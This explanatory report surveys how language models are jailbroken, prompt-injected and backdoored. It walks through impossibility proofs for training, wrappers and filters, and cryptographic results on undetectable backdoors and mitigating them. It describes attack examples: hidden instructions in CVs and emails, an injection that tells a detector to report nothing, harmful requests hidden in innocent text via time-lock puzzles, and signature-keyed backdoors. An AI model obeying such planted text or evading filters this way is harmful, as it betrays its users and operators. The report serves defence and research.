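# Can flaws in language models be removed, or only detected and contained?

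## What it means to remove, mitigate, detect or contain a flaw

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and so do AI agents, systems in which a model also searches the web, reads mail or operates other software on someone's behalf. The companies that make the models train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for malware, and to follow the instructions of the people they serve. But users can persuade models to answer requests they were trained to decline, and strangers can take control of them with instructions hidden in web pages and emails. Someone with access to the training data can also plant behaviour that ordinary testing does not reveal. A vulnerability is a property of a model or system that lets an input, or hidden training, make the model act against the interests of its owner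 or its users.

Programmers usually fix vulnerabilities in ordinary software by finding the faulty lines and rewriting them. People disagree about whether anyone can do the same for a language model, and their disagreement is harder to follow because they use a few words, especially "mitigate", for quite different results.

### How a model turns a prompt into text

A prompt is the text a model receives. Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model converts each token into a list of numbers. It uses these numbers to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" gets a high probability and "turnip" a very low one. The program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. *LLM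 Security*, a survey of attacks and defences (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025), describes the model as a function *f* that takes the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ and returns an estimated probability distribution for token *n*+1.

The behaviour of *f* depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set by an automatic training procedure rather than by hand. The largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family has 405 billion of them. Training runs the network over enormous amounts of text and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Developers then fine-tune the result, using people's judgements of its answers to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. A chatbot's refusals come largely from this later stage. They are tendencies spread across the parameters, so a programmer who learns of a bad answer has no line of code to correct. In *You can't solve AI security problems with more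 AI*, Willison (2022) complained that nobody, including the makers, fully understood what these models could do. Researchers have since learned to interpret parts of a model's inner workings, but they still cannot derive from its parameters a list of the inputs that will make it misbehave.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, suppose a developer has trained a homework tutor never to give away the final answer. If a pupil asks it for a short story in which a teacher reads out the answer to question four, and the story contains the answer, the pupil has jailbroken the tutor. Jailbreaks matter more when the refusal is meant to prevent serious harm. They can enable cyberattacks and personalised phishing messages, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can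 be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. The victim is often the person using the model. For example, a recruiter asks a model whether a CV meets a job's requirements, but the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model follows that sentence instead of treating it as part of the material to assess. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that attackers have also used prompt injection on real products, for instance to steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant.

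A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model so that it appears only on inputs they choose. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine a tax authority that buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. The model is 90 per cent accurate on ordinary returns, so the authority is satisfied. But the seller has built it so that a tiny secret change to any return, such as writing "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street", changes the verdict from fraud to honest. The seller then charges tax evaders to learn what to change. This model only classifies documents, but language models can have backdoors too. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal note that the trigger may be a single character, a word or a whole sentence, and that the model behaves normally without it. Good average performance is therefore no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

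### Why programmers could fix SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older problem. SQL is a language in which programs give commands to databases. Suppose a library's website has a box for an author's name, and a careless programmer builds the database command by joining "find the books whose author is" to whatever the visitor types. Typing a name returns a list of books, but typing text that ends the first command and begins another can get the database to carry out the second one. In the 2010s, SQL injection led to large data breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government, among others.

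The fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database engine interprets the command without using the text, so the text can only fill the placeholder. If someone types a command into the search box, the database searches for an author with that name. Programmers can still forget to use parameterised queries, but, as Willison stressed, the repair is then obvious and certain to work.

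A language model has no such gap to fill. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the email it is to summarise as one run of tokens, and predicts what follows. Mint's *Why AI systems may never be secure* explains that the model answers questions and tries to follow commands in that text, whoever wrote them. In 2022 Willison asked for an interface with separate, independently treated slots for instructions and for input. Most vendors now offer something that looks like this, with a "system prompt" for the developer's instructions, but in a note of August 2024 he found that it did not reliably stop the model from following instructions in the input. The developer sees two separate slots, but the model receives their contents as one sequence, and only training inclines it to favour one over the other.

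### The NCSC's "inherently confusable" deputy

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, based its position on this difference. In December 2025 it published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He had noticed that security professionals with a background in web applications treated prompt injection and SQL injection as the same problem, and he thought this was dangerous because it led them to expect the same kind of fix.

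David C proposed a different comparison, the "confused deputy", which is a program with wide powers that someone with few powers tricks into using them on his behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the cyber agencies of five countries, including the NCSC, gives an example. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent, and the records look legitimate because a trusted agent did it all. Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argued that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it has no internal distinction between data and instruction for a repair to enforce. Defenders can train models to rank instructions above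 data, mark which parts of a prompt are data, or try to spot attacks. In his view, all of these impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

He wrote that it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, and that the best to hope for is to make attacks less likely or less harmful. Without a built-in boundary between instructions and data, nobody can guarantee that a model will respect the difference, though it might still learn to do so almost always. How reliably it does so, and whether that is enough for a given use, must be tested by experiment because neither can be determined from the architecture alone.

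The practical advice starts with designing the system on the assumption that the model will fall for an injection. Developers should ask what the worst outcome would be if the attacker could directly use every tool the model has, and then limit those tools with deterministic code outside the model. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A company wouldn't let a random correspondent use its payment system, so a model reading mail from random correspondents shouldn't have access to it either.

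The next step after design is hardening, which lowers the odds that an injection works. Marking outside content, for example with tags, helps somewhat. Teams should be wary of blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways, and buyers should distrust any claim that a product can "stop" prompt injection. The last step is monitoring. An attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right, so a team that logs the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and investigates failed calls, may notice the early tries. David C concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. Under the stricter joint guidance of May 2026, organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

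### One poisoned email, four responses

A plumbing firm has an assistant that reads the inbox, summarises messages and can send mail. One morning a supplier's price list arrives. An attacker has added a line, in white letters on a white background, that tells the assistant to forward the firm's last ten invoices to an outside address. (In the agencies' own version of this scenario, the email persuades the agent to download malware.)

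Removing a flaw means changing the model so that it no longer has the flaw. The developer retrains the model until it treats the hidden line as just another part of the price list. If the flaw is gone, no wording of the line will work, including wordings nobody has thought of yet. If a developer tries ten thousand wordings and none works, that is some evidence that the flaw has been removed, but not proof.

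Mitigation means making the outcome correct or less harmful, whether or not anyone has found the flaw or the attack. The firm could add a step that copies only product codes and prices from each supplier's message into a fixed form, and give the assistant the form instead of the message. The hidden line would never reach the model, so the summary would be correct and the invoices would stay where they are, but nobody at the firm would learn that the email was poisoned. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this kind of defence to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm when there are none.

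Detection means recognising that something is adversarial or harmful, so that a person or system can act. A guard classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them, might flag the price list. A probe might also flag it. This is a small classifier that takes as input the assistant's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce the next token. How much a flag helps depends on the response to it. If an employee first sees the flag in a log the next day, it is too late to stop the invoices from being sent.

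Containment limits what the assistant can do, so that the harm is bounded even if it falls for the line. Suppose the assistant may write drafts, but only an employee can send them. Even a completely successful hijack then produces only one strange draft in a folder, although the model is still as easy to fool as before. Researchers have designed whole architectures on this principle. A firm can also combine containment with the other responses in a layered defence, which arranges several safeguards so that an attack must get past all of them.

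Published documents use these words less consistently than this report does, so a security officer and a cryptographer who both report that they have "mitigated" an attack may have done very different things. In security guidance "mitigation" covers any reduction of risk, so the agencies' mitigations include access limits and monitoring, which this report calls containment and detection. David C uses "totally mitigated" to mean something closer to a complete fix. Cryptographers use the word more narrowly. Goldwasser and colleagues require a secure mitigator to produce accurate output that is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, but the mitigator never has to identify the backdoor or the attack. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) counts either mitigation or detection as a success. Under its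 definitions, a defence holds if it answers the attacker's questions mostly correctly or if it flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.

### How researchers score a defence

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is commonly counted either by attempt or by goal. Suppose testers choose 50 harmful goals, make 100 attempts at each, and succeed exactly once per goal. The attack success rate is 1 per cent by attempt and 100 per cent by goal. The rate by goal matters more when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent after 100 attempts and over 99 per cent after 500. This arithmetic underlies Willison's remark that in security a solution that works 99 per cent of the time is no good. He allowed that 95 per cent might be enough for some applications, where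 little harm can follow.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a defence should also be judged by its false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks. Willison recalls web forums in the 2000s that deleted anything resembling HTML code to keep out malicious scripts, which left their users unable to discuss HTML. A filter for prompt injections could likewise block a request to translate an article about prompt injections. Even a guard classifier that blocks only 1 per cent of harmless requests will turn away 10,000 in every million. If the same traffic also contains 100 attacks and the classifier catches 95 of them, more than 99 per cent of the requests it blocks are harmless.

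The attack success rate also depends on who does the attacking. In a fixed test, researchers run a set list of old attacks against the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Willison's favourite example is an injection by Marco Bueno, aimed at a system in which a second model checks for injections. The text hijacks the first model and includes an instruction for the detector to report that no injection took place. A list of attacks compiled before the detector existed would contain no such attack. In 2025, researchers ran well-resourced adaptive attacks against a dozen published defences. Most of the defences failed, although the majority had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. A low rate in a fixed test therefore shows that a defence stops the listed attacks, but gives very little evidence that it will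 stop new ones. A low rate in an adaptive test is better evidence, but its strength depends on the attackers' skill and budget.

### What people expect to work

Optimists expect developers to train the flaws away. They reason that models learned to refuse and to follow instructions through training, so better examples and stronger practice attacks can teach them to do both reliably. Their argument depends on whether training against known attacks also protects models against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

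Other researchers hope to neutralise flaws without finding them, which would be especially useful against backdoors because a competent attacker will have hidden them well. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can work for tasks whose correct answers follow fairly simple mathematical patterns, and they call their results preliminary evidence for real-world models. No comparably simple pattern is known for tasks such as replying to an email.

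Advocates of detection hold that a defender can leave the flaw in place as long as a classifier, a probe or a human reviewer catches its use in time. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt defeats it. He concludes that defenders need standing teams to look for new attacks before criminals do, constant updates to defenses against whatever those teams find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover when an attack gets through. Help Net Security reports that he aims to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford.

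The remaining position is that designers must assume the flaw and contain it. Willison suggested as early as 2022 that people might have to learn to live with prompt injection, and that some systems should perhaps not exist until someone solves it. David C's design advice rests on the same assumption. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, of the software security project OWASP, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a London security conference in June 2026. The difficulty with containment is that it makes systems less useful. The Record quotes the author of the rule that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, who conceded that the rule would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

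## Proofs that no defence of a given kind is complete

Only a proof can show that no defence of a given kind will stop every attack, because an experiment shows only whether a particular defence stopped the attacks it was tested against. Researchers have published several such proofs since 2023. Each covers only the models and defences that meet its assumptions, though some of the papers' titles suggest that the question is settled.

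### Training that leaves a behaviour possible

Suppose a developer trains a model until it insults people in only one conversation in a billion. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a suitable prompt can still bring the insults back. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

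*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

*P*₋ gives the probability of a text under the ill-behaved source, *P*₊ gives its probability under the well-behaved source, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved source. Training makes α small. But α is only the weight before anyone has typed anything. A prompt shifts it in the way that evidence shifts a belief, so text that would be more typical of the ill-behaved source moves weight towards that source. After a prompt *s*, the odds of the ill-behaved source against the well-behaved one are

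α/(1 − α) × *P*₋(*s*)/*P*₊(*s*).

If α is one in a billion and each sentence of the prompt is 100 times more likely under the ill-behaved source, five sentences multiply that source's odds by ten billion, to ten to one in its favour. If longer training had made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would have needed only two more sentences.

The theorem makes this precise by giving every sentence a behaviour score from −1 to +1. It has two main assumptions. The ill-behaved source must have an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever prompt comes first. Each further sentence drawn from that source must also favour it over the well-behaved source by more than β on average, where β is measured on the scale of the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Then some prompt of

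(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any positive ε. The proof adds up the gains. Over *k* sentences the average log ratio exceeds *k*β, and at least one actual prompt must do as well as the average. The attacker uses that prompt. In the example above β is about 4.6, so with ε at 0.1 the formula gives a little over five sentences.

Some common precautions only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the developer puts a text encouraging good behaviour before every conversation, the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to the length of that text. If the system generates *n* answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs (log *n*)/β extra sentences. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become part of the text and count in favour of the well-behaved source, so the attacker must outweigh them too.

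Wolf and colleagues tried this on a chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and prompted the original model with text the copy had written. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences, close to what their estimates of α and β implied. A preset prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. This supports the mechanism, although being disagreeable is very different from explaining how to build a weapon.

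The theorem does not apply if α is exactly zero, which is removal in the strict sense. A limit on prompt length can also keep the attacker below the required number of sentences. The assumption about β is more doubtful. If the training data contain many conversations in which a user writes vile things and the assistant declines, vile text is also quite likely under the well-behaved source, and a longer prompt may stop shifting the odds. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the bound changes if β shrinks as the prompt grows. However, their measurements suggest that alignment training can increase β, which was about five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before that training. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish from good behaviour.

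Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion using geometry. They split a prompt into a concept, such as how to pick a lock, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. For a given harmful concept there are *n* possible answers, some harmful and some safe, and the model assigns each a probability. These *n* probabilities are the coordinates of a point. If the harmful answers have a total probability of at least *p*, the point lies in the "harmful zone". If *p* is 1 per cent, an attacker whose prompt puts the point in that zone can expect a harmful answer within about 100 tries. The attacker is "ε-bounded": rewording can move the point towards the harmful zone by a distance of at most ε.

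They also assume that alignment training leaves the harmful answers possible. If one then picks a model at random from those that the training might have produced, the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − γₛ(1 − Φ(*a* + ε√(*n* − 1))).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *a* rises with the share of answers that are harmful. The proof uses the fact that in a space with thousands of dimensions, hardly any of the volume lies far from a large region. With 10,001 possible answers, 200 of them harmful, and *p* at 1 per cent, *a* is about 10, and 1 − Φ is around 10⁻²³ even if the attacker cannot move the point. A model with randomly chosen probabilities would give harmful answers about 2 per cent of the time, which is already over the 1 per cent threshold.

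But developers don't choose the probabilities at random. The factor γₛ measures how densely the trained models are concentrated in the region that the attacker cannot reach, compared with an even spread. Good alignment training would put them all there. γₛ would then be so large that the attacker's guaranteed probability of success would be zero or below, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. Su and colleagues do state that the models must not be concentrated in an extremely safe area, but this is a large exception to a result they call "Jailbreak is unavoidable". The theorem also assumes that some rewording moves the model by ε towards harm, so the bounded adversary is stronger than its name suggests.

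Their analysis did lead to a useful change in training. The usual method penalises a model for departing from its earlier version's responses, even on harmful prompts, where those responses may have been bad. They instead compared the model's response with the earlier version's response to a safer form of the prompt. On HarmBench, a standard test, the average share of attacks that succeeded fell from 42 to 37 per cent.

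### A proof that assumes a strongest model

Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024), in *Jailbreak Paradox*, claim that for some models nobody can build a highly accurate jailbreak classifier. Their proof supposes that *G*, the most powerful model that can be jailbroken, has a good classifier, where power means accuracy and alignment together. Someone could then attach the classifier to *G*, so that the combination gives a safe reply whenever it detects a jailbreak. The combination would be more powerful than *G*, which contradicts the assumption that *G* is the most powerful, so they conclude that the classifier cannot exist.

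The proof doesn't work. It assumes that some model *G* is the strongest that can be jailbroken, but for every model that can be jailbroken there may be a slightly better one that can also be jailbroken. The same reasoning would show that nobody can add one to a number: let *N* be the largest whole number, observe that *N* + 1 would be larger, and conclude that the addition is impossible. That contradiction only refutes the existence of a largest number. Even if a strongest jailbreakable model did exist, a perfect classifier would produce a combination that *cannot* be jailbroken. There would be no contradiction, because that combination would not belong to the group in which *G* was the strongest.

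Rao and colleagues also claim that a weaker model can never detect all the jailbreaks of a stronger one. They call a model stronger if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. The claim is plausible in many cases, but their proof treats being worse at a task as being unable to recognise an attack that involves it. A model that can't read Tamil could still notice that a message is in Tamil and reject it, though it would also reject harmless Tamil messages. In their small case study, three models judged nine responses to jailbreaks translated into Tamil. Llama 2, which barely knows the language, judged none correctly. A version with extra Tamil training got two right. GPT-4o got seven right, but only one of the three responses it had written itself. Rao and colleagues describe the paper as work in progress.

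### Prompts on a line from 0 to 1

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful result about wrappers, which are programs that rewrite each prompt before the model receives it. A wrapper is continuous if it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, preserves utility if it leaves safe prompts unchanged, and is complete if every rewritten prompt has a harm score strictly below some threshold. The paper proves that no wrapper has all three properties when the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece, and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

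A simple case shows why. Each prompt is a point on the line from 0 to 1, and its position is its harm score. A question about pruning roses might sit at 0.05 and a blunt request for malware at 0.95. The threshold is 0.5. Everything below it is safe, so the wrapper must leave the prompts at 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous, as these prompts approach 0.5, their rewrites must approach the rewrite of 0.5. But each rewrite is the same as its prompt, so the rewrites approach 0.5 and the wrapper must leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged too. That prompt's score equals the threshold and isn't below it, so the wrapper is incomplete.

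The general proof makes the same argument in topological terms. The prompts that a continuous wrapper leaves unchanged form a closed set, which includes its boundary. The safe prompts form an open set, which in a connected space is missing some of its boundary. A wrapper that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must therefore also leave the boundary prompts outside the safe set unchanged.

On this line, though, the wrapper need not let through anything worse than the boundary prompt. Suppose it folds the line at the middle, sending 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.95 to 0.05. This wrapper is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt above 0.5 safe, so only the prompt at exactly 0.5 is left. If the model answers that prompt with a polite refusal, the theorem still holds but no harm results, as Bhatt and colleagues themselves point out.

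A stronger version of the theorem shows that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if, in some direction from the boundary, harm rises more steeply than ℓ(*K* + 1). Here *K* is the largest factor by which the wrapper stretches the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the largest change in harm score per unit of distance that the wrapper moves a prompt. Our line doesn't meet this condition for any wrapper that moves anything, because the slope is 1 and ℓ(*K* + 1) is at least 2.

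To test the stronger version, the team scored GPT-3.5 Turbo on 82 kinds of prompt arranged on a grid, and 66 were unsafe. They then calculated how different wrappers would change the scores. A wrapper that met the condition left 68 kinds unsafe, including all three that the theorem had predicted. But no developer would choose that wrapper, because it moved prompts at 89.5 degrees to the direction in which harm fell fastest. Another wrapper, which could move a prompt up to eight grid steps towards safety, left none unsafe. The theorem did not apply to it because it was not continuous.

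A wrapper can escape the theorem by giving up continuity. On the line, it could leave everything below 0.5 alone and send everything from 0.5 upwards to 0. It would be complete and preserve utility, but it would treat two nearly identical prompts on either side of 0.5 very differently. A guard classifier does the same when it blocks one prompt and passes a nearly identical one. Bhatt and colleagues therefore exclude from their theorem systems whose classifiers may reject or redirect inputs, along with blocklists, output filters, training and human review. A classifier may still put its cutoff in the wrong place.

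Real prompts are also strings of separate tokens, so no continuous line connects one prompt to another. For finite sets of prompts, the team instead proves that a complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts alone must give two different prompts the same rewrite. This is hardly an objection to such a wrapper, since a filter that replaces every attack with one harmless message does this by design. The team also checked its proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. This guards against errors in the derivation, but it doesn't establish whether a deployed defence is continuous.

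### Filters much weaker than the model

A classifier that blocks harmful prompts has to recognise them, preferably with little compute, since it runs on every prompt. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can recognise the harmful prompts. They consider this speed difference realistic. They also argue that a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and someone would then have to align the filter.

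The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which take little work to set but a large, fixed amount of work to solve. In the standard puzzle, the solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after division by *n*, and does the same to the result, *t* times in all. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring uses the result of the one before. But *n* is the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows them can find the answer with far less work.

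An attacker sets such a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. The attacker hides these digits in an innocent prompt, for example a letter about a garden. A program that writes text normally makes many choices at random, such as whether to start with the roses or the tomatoes, but here the attacker uses the digits to determine those choices. No fast filter can tell these digits from random ones, so none can tell this letter from any other letter about a garden. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. To find the request, the filter would also have to solve the puzzle, which takes longer than the filter can run.

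All this assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning that some calculations cannot be sped up. Cryptographers have good candidates but no proof that any of them works. A quantum computer would break the squaring puzzle, though newer versions may resist one. Ball and colleagues also prove variants in which the model cooperates more closely with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, the proof assumes only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If the model has a public key, the proof assumes public-key encryption. Both variants apply to every filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard of efficiency, so a filter somewhat slower than the model also fails.

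Checking the answers instead of the prompts doesn't always help. The team describes a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs, where the harm is hard to see in the text. They construct a model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. Where harm is easy to recognise, they agree that an output filter is trivial to build. They extend the result to filters that rewrite prompts, provided a hidden watermark can survive the rewriting.

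The paper concedes that the model in its main proof is contrived, since a company that trains its own model has no reason to teach it to solve puzzles hidden in letters about gardens. It replies that contrived weaknesses tend to become real, and cites the theft of over 60 million dollars in 2016 through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once looked like a theoretical curiosity. The result matters most to people who use a model from a supplier they don't trust, who also face the risk of undetectable backdoors. It does not cover defences that use the model's weights or activations, such as probes, which may or may not succeed. It shows that no fast filter works for every possible model, but a particular model may still have a good one, so the result does not support the broad conclusion that safety "cannot be achieved" with external filters.

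### Judging text by its meaning

Even a filter with plenty of computing time may lack the information it needs. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) study filters that judge what a text means instead of looking for forbidden words. They start with computer code, using Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can correctly sort all possible programs into malicious and harmless. Glukhov and colleagues note that the theorem strictly applies to ideal machines with unlimited memory. The theorem also allows a filter to reject every program it cannot verify, though this raises the false refusal rate.

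Their other theorem applies to texts of limited length. Suppose a user can ask the model to write its answer in a code that the filter can't decode. Then "The tomatoes need more water" might stand for part of a malware program. If the filter must block every text that the user could decode into something forbidden, it must either block everything or permit everything. The proof pairs permitted texts with forbidden ones. Any such pairing is a possible code, so any permitted text might stand for a forbidden one. Even if the filter permits only two answers, a user could in principle treat them as one and zero and extract a forbidden document through a long series of answers.

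The weak point is that the model has to learn the code from somewhere, usually the prompt. A filter that reads the prompt together with the answer may find the code there, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their theorem does not cover such a filter. The model must also apply the code without mistakes. They noted in 2023 that models often failed at this, but expected tools for running programs to fix it.

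Users can also split a harmful task into harmless pieces, request each piece in a separate conversation and combine the answers. Each answer is harmless, so a filter that judges them one at a time has no grounds to block any. The user needs to know how the pieces fit together, which rules out many novices. A provider could allow only a fixed list of approved prompts and answers, but this would reduce the model to a lookup table. The paper recommends ordinary security measures instead, such as monitoring users and restricting which data and tools an untrusted source can reach.

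### Which defences the proofs rule out

Wolf and colleagues prove that training can't guarantee safety if the bad behaviour remains possible and stays distinguishable through a long prompt. Su and colleagues rule out such a guarantee only if training has failed to concentrate models where the attacker can't reach. Bhatt and colleagues prove that a wrapper can't be complete if it rewrites prompts continuously and leaves safe ones unchanged. Ball and colleagues rule out a fast filter that works for every model, and Glukhov and colleagues rule out a filter that reliably determines meaning from the answer alone. Rao and colleagues rule out nothing, because their main proof fails. None of these theorems shows that a defence must fail if it combines training the model, blocking suspicious prompts, reading the model's activations and limiting its tools.

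Even where a theorem applies, proving that some attack exists does not show how hard it is to find. Every combination lock opens to some combination, but a thief who can try all the settings of a three-digit lock in an afternoon cannot do the same with a twelve-digit lock that jams after five mistakes. Wolf and colleagues come closest to measuring the difficulty, since they bound the length of the prompt. But there are astronomically many five-sentence prompts, and their method of picking a good one needs a stand-in for the ill-behaved source. Experiments are needed to measure how many attempts a real attacker needs, and how many he gets before someone closes his account.

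## Proofs that compare mitigation with detection

A defender who cannot recognise an attack may still be able to produce the correct output. Cryptographers have tried to work out when this is possible. They started with backdoors because they can prove that no practical amount of testing will reveal some backdoors.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a fraud much like the one in the tax example. A bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details.

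The company can build such a classifier using digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key and a public key. The holder of the secret key can compute a signature for any message. The signature is a string of digits that depends on the message. Anyone with the public key can check whether a signature is valid, but can't produce a valid one for a new message, even after seeing many others. The classifier runs this check on each application, treating one part as the message and another as a possible signature. An unaltered application has a negligible chance of containing a valid signature, so the classifier gives its normal verdict. If the company has inserted a valid signature, the classifier gives whatever verdict the company wants.

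The backdoor is undetectable only to observers with limited computing power. Someone with unlimited time could try every possible signature until the classifier's output changed, but if signatures are 256 bits long, there are about 10⁷⁷ to try. Without the secret key, no observer whose running time is polynomial can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist.

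A bank that can read the classifier's code is no better at finding such an input, but it may notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check, but they did hide a different backdoor from readers of the code in a simpler type of network. This network calculates many cosines of randomly weighted sums of the input, and only the layer that combines them is trained. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only when it draws the random weights. The weights look random, but adding the key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign and therefore the verdict. To distinguish these weights from honestly drawn ones, the bank would have to solve problems about high-dimensional lattices. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers also relies on the difficulty of such problems. This backdoor is easier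 to steal than the one based on signatures, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

Some obvious precautions fail against these backdoors. The bank could demand proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data, but the company could still have tampered with the random numbers. The bank could also try to destroy the backdoor by training the classifier a little further. However, the paper shows how to convert any neural network into one that has an extra layer, computes the same function and doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A bank would probably notice that its training had no effect. Only experiments can show whether less conspicuous backdoors survive the training of real language models.

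The signature construction works for classifiers of any size, so a bank can't rule out a backdoor in an untrusted supplier's model just by testing it on inputs. The stronger result, that even someone who reads the code can't detect the backdoor, covers only networks with a single layer of random weights. Developers of language models train all the layers, and the proof does not establish whether someone could hide a backdoor in such a model from careful inspection.

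### Getting an answer from random questions

In 2024 Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a defender could neutralise an undetectable backdoor without finding it. They took their method from research in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program *P* adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, which means that it keeps only the last two digits. It is wrong on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random, and its user doesn't know which. To add 37 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 68, and asks *P* three questions:

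- 37 + 68, which gives 5;
- 45 − 68, which gives 77;
- 5 + 77, which gives 82.

The 68 cancels out, so 82 is the answer to the original question. In general, the user replaces *P*(*x*, +, *y*) with

*P*(*P*(*x*, +, *u*), +, *P*(*y*, −, *u*)),

where *u* is a new random number each time.

If the three calls fail independently, they all succeed with probability 0.85³, or about 0.61, which is worse than asking *P* directly. But if *P* is wrong about 37 + 45, asking again will give the same wrong answer, so the user needs a new random number to get different questions. By taking the majority answer from 101 random numbers, the user gets the right sum about 99 per cent of the time, provided the trials are independent, without ever learning which sums *P* gets wrong.

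An attacker would choose where to put the errors. To spoil 37 + 45, he could make *P* fail on every sum that starts with 37. These are only 1 per cent of all sums modulo 100, but they would always include one of the user's three questions. To resist a backdoor, each question, taken by itself, must therefore be a random draw from the ordinary inputs. A model that is right about nearly all ordinary inputs is then right about nearly all the questions, wherever the attacker put the errors. Computing the answer to a particular question from the answers to such random questions is called random self-reduction.

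### Local and global mitigation

A local mitigator uses this idea to answer one input at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues built one for models that predict a number when the true relationship is close to linear. Suppose a model values houses from features such as floor area and age, and an attacker has spoiled its valuation of one particular house. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through the house in the space of features, and asks the model to value those points instead of the house. If they lie 3 and 5 units from the house in the same direction and the model values them at £160,000 and £200,000, the value rises by £20,000 per unit, so the defender estimates that the house is worth £100,000. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median estimate, so that a few spoiled points don't matter.

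The defender has to favour points far from the house, so that each point is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ball. If he picked points evenly along each line, too many would lie near the house. For a house at the centre of a 20-dimensional ball, half of them would fall within half the radius, a region with less than a millionth of the ball's volume. An attacker could spoil that whole region without noticeably reducing the model's accuracy.

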